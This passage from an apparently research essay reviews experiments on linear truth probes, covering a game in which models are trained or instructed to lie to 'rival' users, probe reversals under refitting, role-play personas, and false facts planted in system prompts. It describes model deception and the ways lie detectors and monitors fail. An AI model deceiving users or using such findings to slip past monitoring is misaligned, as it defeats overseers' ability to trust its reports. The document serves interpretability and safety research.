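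On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. The probe's AUROC for truth is the chance that a trial with a true bit of 1 scores above a trial with a true bit of 0. For the prescribed answer, the two groups swap places, so AUROC is the chance that a trial with a true bit of 0 scores higher. In any pair, one trial or the other must score higher (a tie counts as half for each), so

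AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.8 and 0.2, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.9 and 0.7. Of the four possible pairs, only 0.8 against 0.7 gives the trial with a true bit of 1 the higher score, so AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A truth probe that scores 0.05 on rival trials would score 0.95 on the same trials as a probe for the prescribed answer. The equation can't determine which description is better, but a score below 0.5 is what we should expect if the probe had learned the prescribed answer from the start.

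### Two probes on the same activations

To separate the two labels, Jayabahu fitted another probe on ally and rival trials together, always using the true bit as the label. The prescribed answer is wrong on about half of these trials, so it no longer works as a substitute for truth. The table shows last-layer AUROC for the true bit on about 150 rival trials not used to fit either probe.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
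|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 already shows that the vectors contain information about the bit, since reversing the ranking would give 0.994. But deciding to reverse it requires knowing that a rival is asking. The mixed probe has to use the same rule for both kinds of trial.

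The mixed probe could not do this with a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's identity. The bit is 1 when an ally should hear 1 or a rival should hear 0, and 0 in the other two cases. No weighted sum can separate these two groups, for the same reason that a linear probe failed before normalization in the toy model. The mixed probe must therefore use something else in the vector that carries the bit. However, Jayabahu did not keep the probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the results confirm only that it works on rival trials.

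Here too, the result depended on the layer. In the trained Gemma model, the mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 of 42 and stayed there. The ally probe also read the bit correctly in the middle layers, but in one run it fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was at zero from layer 29 onwards.

### Models whose probes did not reverse

The last two models in the table had learned a poor strategy. They answered allies correctly but gave every rival the same value regardless of the bit, so about half of their answers to rivals were false. The prescribed answer to rivals was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked the prescribed answer should have reversed for these models too. The ally probes did not reverse, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

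So the reversal seems to depend on what the model has learned to do, not just on what the game prescribes. This would fit a probe that tracks the answer the model is about to give better than one that tracks the prescribed answer. In models that deceive reliably, these two answers are the same. Comparing them on trials where the model makes a mistake could separate the two explanations, but the results do not include that comparison.

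The share of false answers alone does not predict the reversal. The instructed Gemma model deceived rivals less often than the trained Llama model, but its probe reversed more completely. The change can also be abrupt within a single training run. Jayabahu followed three runs of Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version of the game, in which the model answers with the digit itself. The ally probe stayed at 1.000 until the model was deceiving rivals at least 90% of the time, then fell to almost zero. The middle layers encoded the bit throughout.

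### Refitting can create a reversal

Researchers who compare prompts sometimes fit a new probe for each one. To test the effect of this, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, again in the version without letters. One wording was the reference. On the other fourteen, newly fitted ally probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as though some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

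Jayabahu then fitted an ally probe on the reference wording, froze it and applied it to the other fourteen wordings. Its AUROC never fell below 0.875. For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial for that wording correctly, even though their boundaries differed, so no test on ally trials could have shown which one would fail on rival trials.

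Although fitting a probe afresh could hide a reversal with contrast-consistent search (CCS), here it produced one. But freezing the probe is not always better. When Jayabahu froze mixed probes and applied them to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. If frozen and refitted probes disagree, the difference may lie in the probe or in the activations, and reporting only one result would hide the disagreement.

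### How far the game's result extends

The prompt states the secret bit, which is not a fact the model has stored, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy that attention has carried to the last position. The variant in which the model works out the bit partly addresses this. For example, its prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was probably not reading a copied word. But all the information still came from the prompt. This model also deceived rivals in only about half of the trials, and three attempts failed to train a model to play this version reliably.

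The mixed probe was also trained on about 700 trials, compared with 350 for the ally probe. Without a comparison using equal numbers of trials, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Fitting a mixed probe also requires examples of deception labeled with the true answers, which aren't available to someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving.

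The model may not use a bit that a probe can read. Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, by up to 1.35 times the length of a typical vector, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In an instructed model, on rival trials with a true bit of 1, pushes along the mixed direction at layer 32 varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. Pushes along the ally direction, whose probe read the truth less well, varied it between 16% and 93%.

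### Older objections to belief probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already described the general problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on statements without negation and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without "not".

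Better training data can remove that confusion, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can remove all such confusions. Experimenters can label only statements that are clearly true or false, and the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online, acceptable to say in public, or "believed by person X". A probe that had learned any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests.

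Their other objection is that accurate predictions need not be the model's beliefs. Someone could forecast share prices accurately by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they wouldn't be what he believes. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to count as a representation of truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. Jayabahu's mixed probe shows that the first condition holds in the game, but the steering results leave the second in doubt.

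Methods that need no labels have a similar problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses in CCS are no reason to expect it to find truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

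- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0
- confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The total loss is zero, the best possible score. A linear probe may not be able to find every such property in the activations, but truth scores no better on these losses than the properties it can find.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS fell to chance at classifying the reviews, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompts instead included a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

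In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong topic for new texts about companies, before Alice had said anything about them, but still classified other texts well. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same difficulty, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different people believe, and one person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. They also note a simpler explanation for the result with explicit opinions: the probe might only detect whether two words in the prompt match.

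A probe meant to detect truth can instead detect the model's own assessment of an answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then judge whether each answer was correct. Lu tested the probes on cases where the model confidently rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one, using vectors from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement. In all eight comparisons, a direction fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers in one subject tended to score endorsed errors higher than rejected correct answers in the other.

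These cases came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, so they are weak evidence about firmly stored facts. The model's judgement of a stored fact normally matches the truth, so an experiment limited to stored facts, with no misleading context, can't show which of the two its probe measures.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four more recent lie detectors on models that had only been prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

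### Changing what counts as true

An experimenter can also change the label a probe learns and see how much the probe changes. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) call a model's representation of truth stable if a probe's boundary moves little when the definition of "true" changes. The revised version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, applies this test to 21 models.

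The researchers used statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one group of the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe. The *retraction rate* is the share of real truths originally classified as true that the retrained probe no longer classified as true.

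The median rates were below 2% for the locations of cities, below 4% for medical treatments and below 8% for definitions of words. The models' answers were much less stable. When a prompt began with 100 of the statements with invented names, the median model stopped endorsing about half of the true statements about cities it had endorsed before. Statements from fiction had less effect, with a median of 27%.

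These results don't show whether the prompt changed the truth readout along with the output. Retraining the probe changed the labels and left the model's activations as they were. The prompt did change the activations, but Dies and colleagues did not apply a probe to true statements that followed the 100 invented ones.

The low rates are also consistent with the large difference between Jayabahu's probes. Dies and colleagues tested real truths, which kept the label "true" under every definition, while Jayabahu tested rival trials, where truth and the prescribed answer disagree. A probe's boundary can look stable on statements where all the possible labels agree and still be uncertain everywhere else.

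### What a reversed probe could mean in a conversation

Jayabahu's argument also bears on the long conversations that reversed Gemma's factuality readout. Neither paper makes this connection, so what follows is an inference.

An empty context is like an ally in the game, and the opposite-day prompt is like a rival. Lampinen and colleagues trained their main probe on both, so they used a form of mixed fitting. Mixed fitting recovered the truth in the game, but in the conversations the readout still reversed. They also kept the same training questions and labels throughout, so the reversal did not come from refitting the probe to each conversation. A probe's failure to separate truth from the answer that a prompt demands therefore can't fully explain the reversal.

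But the probe could still be detecting something other than truth, such as what the current speaker would sincerely assert. The table uses an invented question, "Do chakras give off measurable energy?"

| Context | In the probe's training data? | Factual answer | Answer the context calls for | Speaker's sincere answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes | No |
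| After the chakras conversation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

On opposite day, the assistant gives false answers as part of a game, and nothing suggests that it has changed its mind. The factual answer and the sincere answer are therefore the same in both training contexts, just as truth and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials. The factual and sincere answers differ after the chakras conversation. A probe that had learned the sincere answer would reverse on questions about chakras but keep working on questions about sound in space. Its output would also swing back and forth when two copies of a model argued opposite sides.

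The simpler alternative to role-play is agreement with the assistant's earlier replies. The training could miss this in the same way if the training questions were about subjects that were not in the opposite-day prompt.

There is also evidence that the probe did not learn the speaker's sincere answer. von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe, whose training resembled opposite day, with prompts in which a character privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without any instruction to state it. The probe's AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B was 1.000, so this kind of training can be enough to separate truth from a character's belief, at least in a single exchange. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a direction for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to their truth direction, although they caution that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead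 of belief.

The same tests show how hard it is to rule out every alternative. In one of them, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Of nine earlier probes and variants, eight scored below chance, between 0.032 and 0.393, so they seem to have partly learned whether a reply obeys instructions. The ninth scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on the one about private beliefs. In Gemma 4 31B, one probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for confusion, but only 0.171 when true and false replies both followed a prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther, so something that none of the three tests covered must have caused its errors.

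The reversal also appeared at different layers in the two cases. Jayabahu's ally probes read the bit correctly in the middle of the network and reversed only later, while in the conversations the readout was already reversed at about the first layer where factuality could be read. A badly identified probe may therefore not fully explain the reversal in the conversations. Nobody has shown that the truth about chakras was still readable in Gemma.

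A version of mixed fitting could test this. An experimenter would replay several long conversations on different subjects and follow each with questions about its subject and about general facts. They would then fit one probe to all of the conversations, using the factual labels. The general questions would serve as the ally trials and the subject questions as the rival trials. If the probe worked on a new conversation, the truth would have been readable all along. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have retrieved the fact, or might hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Jayabahu's game mostly avoids this difficulty by stating the bit in every prompt.

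## Models playing people who held false beliefs

If conversations reverse a truth readout because of the role the model is playing, giving the model a role directly might reverse it too. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having models play people whose false beliefs are well documented. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light through space. The models played these roles convincingly, but their truth readouts for such claims moved very little.

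### Falsehoods that Darwin believed and falsehoods he rejected

The study's fifteen personas are ten historical figures, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five unnamed types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 short statements of each kind. The table gives Sturgeon and colleagues' examples for Darwin.

| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
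|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between *believed falsehoods*, such as the aether claim, and *rejected falsehoods*, such as the claim about the Sun. A readout that tracks only truth should respond to both in the same way, while one that tracks the persona's opinions should score the aether claim higher once the model is playing Darwin. The two sets cover similar topics but are only loosely matched, because the instructions for believed falsehoods called for superseded theories and outdated medicine, while those for rejected falsehoods also called for invented historical events.

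Two methods create a persona without changing the model's weights. One is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which describes the person's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge. The other puts up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the person's life in the context, without ever naming the person. The Darwin prompt doesn't mention the aether, and the question-answer pairs are biographical. So there is no contextual claim in the strict sense, and only the role implies that the stored fact is wrong.

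The system prompt worked well for creating a character. Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character on every question about its identity, such as its name and birthplace. Its replies to open-ended questions scored 59 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 5 for the ordinary assistant.

### A scale from false to true

The researchers trained the probe, a logistic regression, on 800 true and 800 false plain-text statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. They then put each test statement in a user message after the persona prompt and read the vector at the statement's last token. Their main results come from layer 56 of 80 in Llama and layer 24 of 36 in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

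A logistic regression's raw scores have no natural unit, so the researchers put them on a calibrated scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

calibrated score = (s − μ_false) / (μ_true − μ_false)

Here s is the statement's raw score, and the two μ's are the average raw scores of false and true statements. If these averages were −6 and +4, a statement whose raw score rose from −2 to −1 would go from 0.4 to 0.5 on the calibrated scale. The paper calls this change in calibrated score, here +0.1, the *lift*.

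Two behavioural tests accompany the probe, both adapted from earlier work on facts that researchers implanted in models. In the *challenge test*, the model's turn already contains the false claim, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judges whether the persona defends the claim. In the *generalization test*, the user instead asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge checks whether the reply is consistent with the claim.

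Three kinds of further training produce larger lifts. *Persona fine-tuning* trains the model on 300 replies in character. *Character training* teaches it to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on its own self-descriptions in that role. The third kind trains the model on bad medical advice. Training on such narrow harmful material can lead to broadly malicious behaviour, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The table gives the results for Llama.

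| Training | Lift | Claims defended when challenged | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its lift was measured on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the persona lifts were measured on beliefs like Darwin's. The behavioural rates for emergent misalignment also cover a wider range of claims.

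Believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on Llama after persona fine-tuning, so they must already have scored about 0.38 before it. Accepted truths, such as natural selection, scored 0.86. The probe evidently gives higher scores to claims that educated people once believed than to ordinary falsehoods. The researchers also did not first check that the model had learned that each claim was false, so it may have had no firmly stored fact contradicting some of them.

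Sturgeon and colleagues treat the low rate of defence after persona fine-tuning as a sign that the models aren't committed to the claims. In one of their examples, the model playing Darwin states that the aether exists, and when challenged replies that he is no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. But the Darwin prompt tells the model to be modest and to acknowledge uncertainty, so it may have backed down to stay in character. The probe results give some support to Sturgeon and colleagues' interpretation, because the models defended a claim slightly more often when training had raised the claim's probe score more (r = 0.15).

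### Why a small lift and a large gap are compatible

The paper shows the calibrated lifts for the system prompt and the biographical pairs only in a chart, without exact values. An appendix gives the changes in raw scores at layer 30 of Llama, averaged over the fifteen personas.

| Statements | System prompt | 10 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple truths | −2.38 | −3.44 | −3.26 |
| Accepted truths | −1.61 | −2.16 | −1.84 |
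| Rejected falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.78 | −1.38 |
| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Gap between the two kinds of falsehood | +0.97 | +0.88 | +0.88 |

Every score fell, including those of believed falsehoods. At this layer, playing Darwin did not make the aether claim score as more true in absolute terms. But rejected falsehoods fell further, and the difference between the two changes is what the paper calls the *protection gap*:

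gap = (change in believed falsehoods) − (change in rejected falsehoods)

For the system prompt, this is −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. At layer 56, it is +0.86 for the system prompt and +0.46 for 32 pairs. The lift shows whether a believed falsehood has moved towards the average true statement. The gap shows whether it has done better than a falsehood the persona would have rejected, and can be positive even when both have fallen.

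The two measures also use different units. The gap of +0.86 is in raw scores, while the lift of +0.05 for persona fine-tuning is on the calibrated scale. Sturgeon and colleagues report the gap for character training at layer 56 in both units, as +0.56 in raw scores and +0.04 on the calibrated scale with the original probe. If the same ratio holds, the gap of +0.86 would be roughly 0.06 on the calibrated scale, or 6% of the distance from false to true. The calibrated results for Qwen are similar, with a gap of +0.033 for both methods, though it was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas with the system prompt and 12 with the pairs.

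On Llama, the gap was positive for all fifteen personas, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a reliable average difference can still be a poor guide to any one statement. In the data released with an earlier version of the paper, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), the raw scores of the 120 falsehoods Darwin believed have a standard deviation of about 5 in Qwen. If Llama's scores were as spread out, a gap of 0.86 would mean that a random believed falsehood outscored a random rejected one about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

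The general fall in scores makes the probe's usual cut-off meaningless here. A simple truth such as "the Sun is larger than the Moon" scores about +2.0 at layer 30 without a persona. Simple truths fell by an average of 2.4 under the system prompt, which would put many of them on the "false" side too. The fact that believed falsehoods stayed on that side therefore proves little. Because chat formatting shifts all the scores, the researchers report differences between groups.

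Layer 30 also may not be a good measure of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format. It did in Llama's deeper layers but was no better than chance in the shallower ones, so they prefer layer 56. The layer-30 table still shows how a gap arises.

Calibration can also greatly change the size of an effect. The gap for character training was +0.04 on Llama with the original probe, +0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, and +0.39 with the original direction but new averages for true and false statements. Presumably true and false statements score closer together in the trained model, so the same shift covers a larger part of the distance between them. A prompt could also bring their scores closer together. With 32 pairs in the context, simple truths fell by 1.1 more than blatant falsehoods did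 at layer 30. To measure how far a persona prompt moves the aether claim, an experimenter would therefore need to score ordinary true and false statements under the same prompt.

Another result supports the view that the readout mostly matched the stored facts. A model that had fully adopted Darwin's outlook should rate continental drift as less true than facts he accepted. But at layer 30, truths the persona would have rejected did not score significantly lower than accepted truths under any method tested. With the system prompt, they scored 0.21 higher. The two sets were not matched by topic, and the doubts about layer 30 apply here too.

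### More biography, the same gap

The number of question-answer pairs had a strong effect on the model's behaviour.

| Pairs | Identity questions answered in the role | In-character score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

On average, the first pairs had no effect, and then the model adopted the role fairly quickly, much as the formula of Bigelow and colleagues would predict for accumulating examples. But the results varied widely between personas. With enough pairs, the model answered as some of the more famous people 80% to 100% of the time, but never as some of the obscure ones.

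The gap was +0.88 at both 10 and 32 pairs, although the model was twice as likely to answer in the role with 32. Believed and rejected falsehoods both rose by 0.40 from 10 to 32 pairs, so the extra biography did not specifically favour the falsehoods the persona believed. If the gap measured how far the model had adopted the person's point of view, it should have grown. The differences between personas also cast doubt on that interpretation. With 32 pairs, the largest gap was for an unnamed radio engineer of the 1930s (+1.24), while Nixon, surely one of the easier people to recognise, had one of the two smallest (+0.26).

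The control experiments suggest another explanation, which is that text about the lives of people from the past may simply make old-fashioned ideas fit the context better. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced each persona's pairs with a random mixture from the other fourteen personas, the gap on Llama was +0.67. Passages of encyclopedia-style facts gave +0.33 and +0.36. So about three quarters of the gap appeared without the right person's biography, and more than a third without any biography. On Qwen, however, only the matching biographies produced a positive gap, so the effect there seems to depend on the person.

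The model has information about what a persona would believe. The separate direction for the beliefs of a past era was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods that people of that era believed from those they rejected. Some of that accuracy could come from differences in how the two sets were written. But a model could use this kind of information to answer as Darwin without changing its readings along the truth direction.

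### Comparison with the replayed conversations

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Historical personas | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the probe scores | A complete statement | "Yes" or "No" after a question |
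| Position of the reading | Last token of the statement, in the user's turn | Answer word, in the assistant's turn |
| What the context contains | A description or biography of the person | False claims that the assistant makes over many turns |
| Probe training | Plain statements | Questions and answers in chat format, including opposite day |
| Main comparison | Believed and rejected falsehoods | Right and wrong answers to the same question |
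| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |

The number of turns alone probably doesn't explain the different results, since 32 question-answer pairs already make a conversation of 32 exchanges, although these are much shorter than the exchanges about consciousness.

The choice of model is not a sufficient explanation either, because a role can also disrupt a truth probe in Llama 3.3 70B. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told this model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then read its activations over true and false statements in the assistant's turn. This one-line instruction made probes trained on ordinary truths almost useless, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on this prompt and all their other material did well. But Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie when the user has asked for false ones, so that probe may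 have learned whether a statement meets the user's expectations rather than whether it is true.

This experiment differs from the Darwin one in two ways. First, a dishonest person is supposed to say false things, while Darwin is supposed to say what he thinks. Second, the statements were in the assistant's turn, where they count as the model's own words. By contrast, when a user writes that the aether transmits light, the model playing Darwin has not yet said whether it agrees. If the readout partly reflects whether the speaker would stand by a statement, a role should affect it much more in the assistant's turn than in the user's.

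Sturgeon and colleagues write that moving the statements to the assistant's turn did not significantly change their results. But the appendix they cite describes a different check, on whether fine-tuning had altered the probe's direction. The paper therefore gives no figures for what may be the most important difference between the two studies.

A reading taken at the answer is also more likely to reflect what the role requires than one taken at the end of a user's statement, when the model may not have begun to form an answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements true or false, under instructions to be honest or to deceive. Just before the reply, probes could predict the label that the instruction called for in both conditions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in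 Gemma 2 9B. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives deceptive instructions, but they trained the probes on the required answers, so the result mainly shows that probes can read the coming answer. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings at the answer word, which comes immediately after the point that Long and colleagues probed and can draw on the same information.

Another likely cause is that the assistant in the replayed conversations made the false claims itself. It told the user about the power of chakras turn after turn, while the Darwin prompt never mentions the aether. If playing a role were enough to reverse the readout, the aether claim should have read as true when the model played Darwin, but it did not. If the readout instead reflects agreement with the assistant's earlier replies, the reading for the aether claim should not change, because Darwin has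 said nothing about it. The persona results therefore fit the second explanation somewhat better, provided that a reading taken during the user's turn can detect a role's opinions at all.

The probe's training seems a less likely cause of the reversals, though nobody has ruled it out. Leaving the opposite-day examples out of the training data made little difference. The remaining possible cause in the training is the difference between plain text and chat format. The check by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that a probe trained on plain text can work in chat format in the deeper layers, but they describe this for chat format in general, not for statements that follow a persona prompt.

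### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could use one model and pair each falsehood Darwin believed with its correction. A system prompt would tell the model to be Darwin, and one of two long conversations of equal length would follow. In one he talks only about his life, and in the other he defends the aether and several other false beliefs. The experimenter would then place every claim in the user's turn and, separately, in the assistant's turn, and score it with two frozen probes, one trained on plain statements and the other on answers in chat format. Some of these claims, such as that bad air causes cholera, should not come up in either conversation.

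| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The readout reverses after talk about his life, but only in the assistant's turn | A role is enough, and readings in the user's turn miss its effect |
| It reverses only after he defends false beliefs, and includes claims that never came up | The model has to act out the role before its opinions affect the readout |
| It reverses only for the claims he defended | The readout follows the assistant's earlier replies |
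| It reverses with only one of the two probes | The probe's training accounts for much of the difference |

Running this on both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B would also show whether the result depends on the model. If neither model's readout reversed in any condition, the reversal in the original conversations would have to come from something particular to them, such as their length in words or their increasingly extreme claims.

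The challenge test comes close to the condition missing from the persona study. It puts the false claim in the model's own turn and then continues the conversation, but the researchers recorded only whether the model defended the claim. Scoring the claim with the probe before and after that turn would show whether a single assertion is enough to change the score.

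## False facts placed in the system prompt

The Darwin prompt never mentioned the aether, so it only implied that some stored facts were wrong. A system prompt can also state a false fact outright. Safety researchers would like the model to believe such a prompt, because they could then test how it behaves when it takes something untrue for granted. Two studies of what these prompts do inside the model seem to conflict. In one, a truth probe scored the false fact as true. In the other, words such as "wrong" appeared in the middle layers as soon as the model had read the false fact.

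### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared several ways of making a model adopt a false fact. By *belief depth* they mean how closely such a fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They measure it in three ways:

- *Generalization*: does the model use the fact in tasks that don't mention it? If it has accepted that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should put 450 into the code for a smart oven.
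- *Robustness*: does the model keep to the fact when told to scrutinise its beliefs, or when someone argues against it?
- *Representation*: do the model's internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true statements?

Only representation involves a readout. For the other two, a language model judged the answers.

The 24 false facts fall into four groups, which differ in how strongly the model's memory contradicts them.

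| Group | Number | Example | Stored fact against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | A recent event |
| After the training data end | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | None |

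The last group therefore does not test an override.

### Four ways to prompt a false fact

For each fact, the researchers had an account of several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, complete with invented evidence. They tried four ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept it:

1. Claude wrote 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between the false account and the true one.
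2. The system prompt contained the false account, and 20 example exchanges followed. In eight of them the assistant answered in line with the false fact, and in twelve it answered unrelated questions correctly.
3. The system prompt contained only the false account.
4. The prompt described the account as false and told the model to pretend it was true.

Slocum and colleagues rank the best written prompt first, the example exchanges second and the pasted account last. Their main results all use the best written prompt, which was carefully selected, so a typical false statement in a system prompt would probably have less effect. The pasted account had the least effect in the system prompt, more when a user presented it, and the most when it appeared as a page returned by a web search.

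### The false answer reads as true

The *standard truth probe* in this study is a logistic regression on layer 35 of Llama's 80. The researchers trained it on 200 answers to two-choice questions about which category something belongs to, such as whether a text about a Colombian airline describes a company. They filled in each answer with either the right or the wrong category.

They then asked two-choice questions about each false fact, such as one with the inverse square law as option A and the inverse cube law as option B. The researchers filled in each letter in turn as the model's reply and applied the probe to it. They counted a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true *and* the right answer as false, so a higher score for the false answer was not enough. A probe that labelled answers by coin toss would meet this standard on 25% of questions.

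With the false system prompt in place, the probe met the criterion on a high share of questions for most of the false facts, but not for the most egregious ones. The paper gives the rates only in a chart. So the readout changed at this layer and position, though it barely changed when the same model played Darwin. Here, as in the long conversations with Gemma, the context stated the false claim and the probe read an answer in the assistant's turn.

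Two further tests weaken the conclusion that the model had come to represent the false fact as true. When the researchers replaced the letters with answers written as sentences, the probe scored the prompted false facts as true less often. Even without a false prompt, the probe often scored the false answers as true, so it may not work well on that format.

In the other test, the researchers added an instruction telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered the probe's rate for prompted facts more than for facts they had trained into the model. The probe's output therefore followed the prompt in both directions, as it would if the probe detected the answer the context calls for.

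### A probe trained on the false facts themselves

Slocum and colleagues say that prompting fools standard truth probes, but they also conclude that the model represents prompted facts differently from genuine knowledge. They base this conclusion on an *adversarial truth probe*, which they train on some of the implanted facts, labelled with their real truth values.

The researchers used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and read layer 15 of 32. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included another 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe succeeds if its direction marks a held-out implanted falsehood as false while still marking true statements as true. The implanted true facts prevent it from succeeding just by detecting which facts the researchers had added.

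The adversarial probe detected most false facts, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions that Slocum and colleagues name were all implanted by training on documents, not by prompting. So even when the standard probe classifies a prompted falsehood as true, the vector can still contain information that distinguishes the falsehood from real truths. Jayabahu's mixed probe recovered the truth in much the same way.

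But the information does not necessarily mark the fact as false. Slocum and colleagues broke down an adversarial probe's direction for the document-trained model and found features that respond to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected, but also features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal rather than unusual. The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly detect that a fact sounds unexpected. The researchers warn that a model may represent a fact distinctively without disbelieving it.

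### Prompted facts give way under challenge

Prompting generalized about as well as training. The prompted model used the false facts in practical tasks, rough estimates and answers in four other languages. The two methods differed when the researchers challenged the model.

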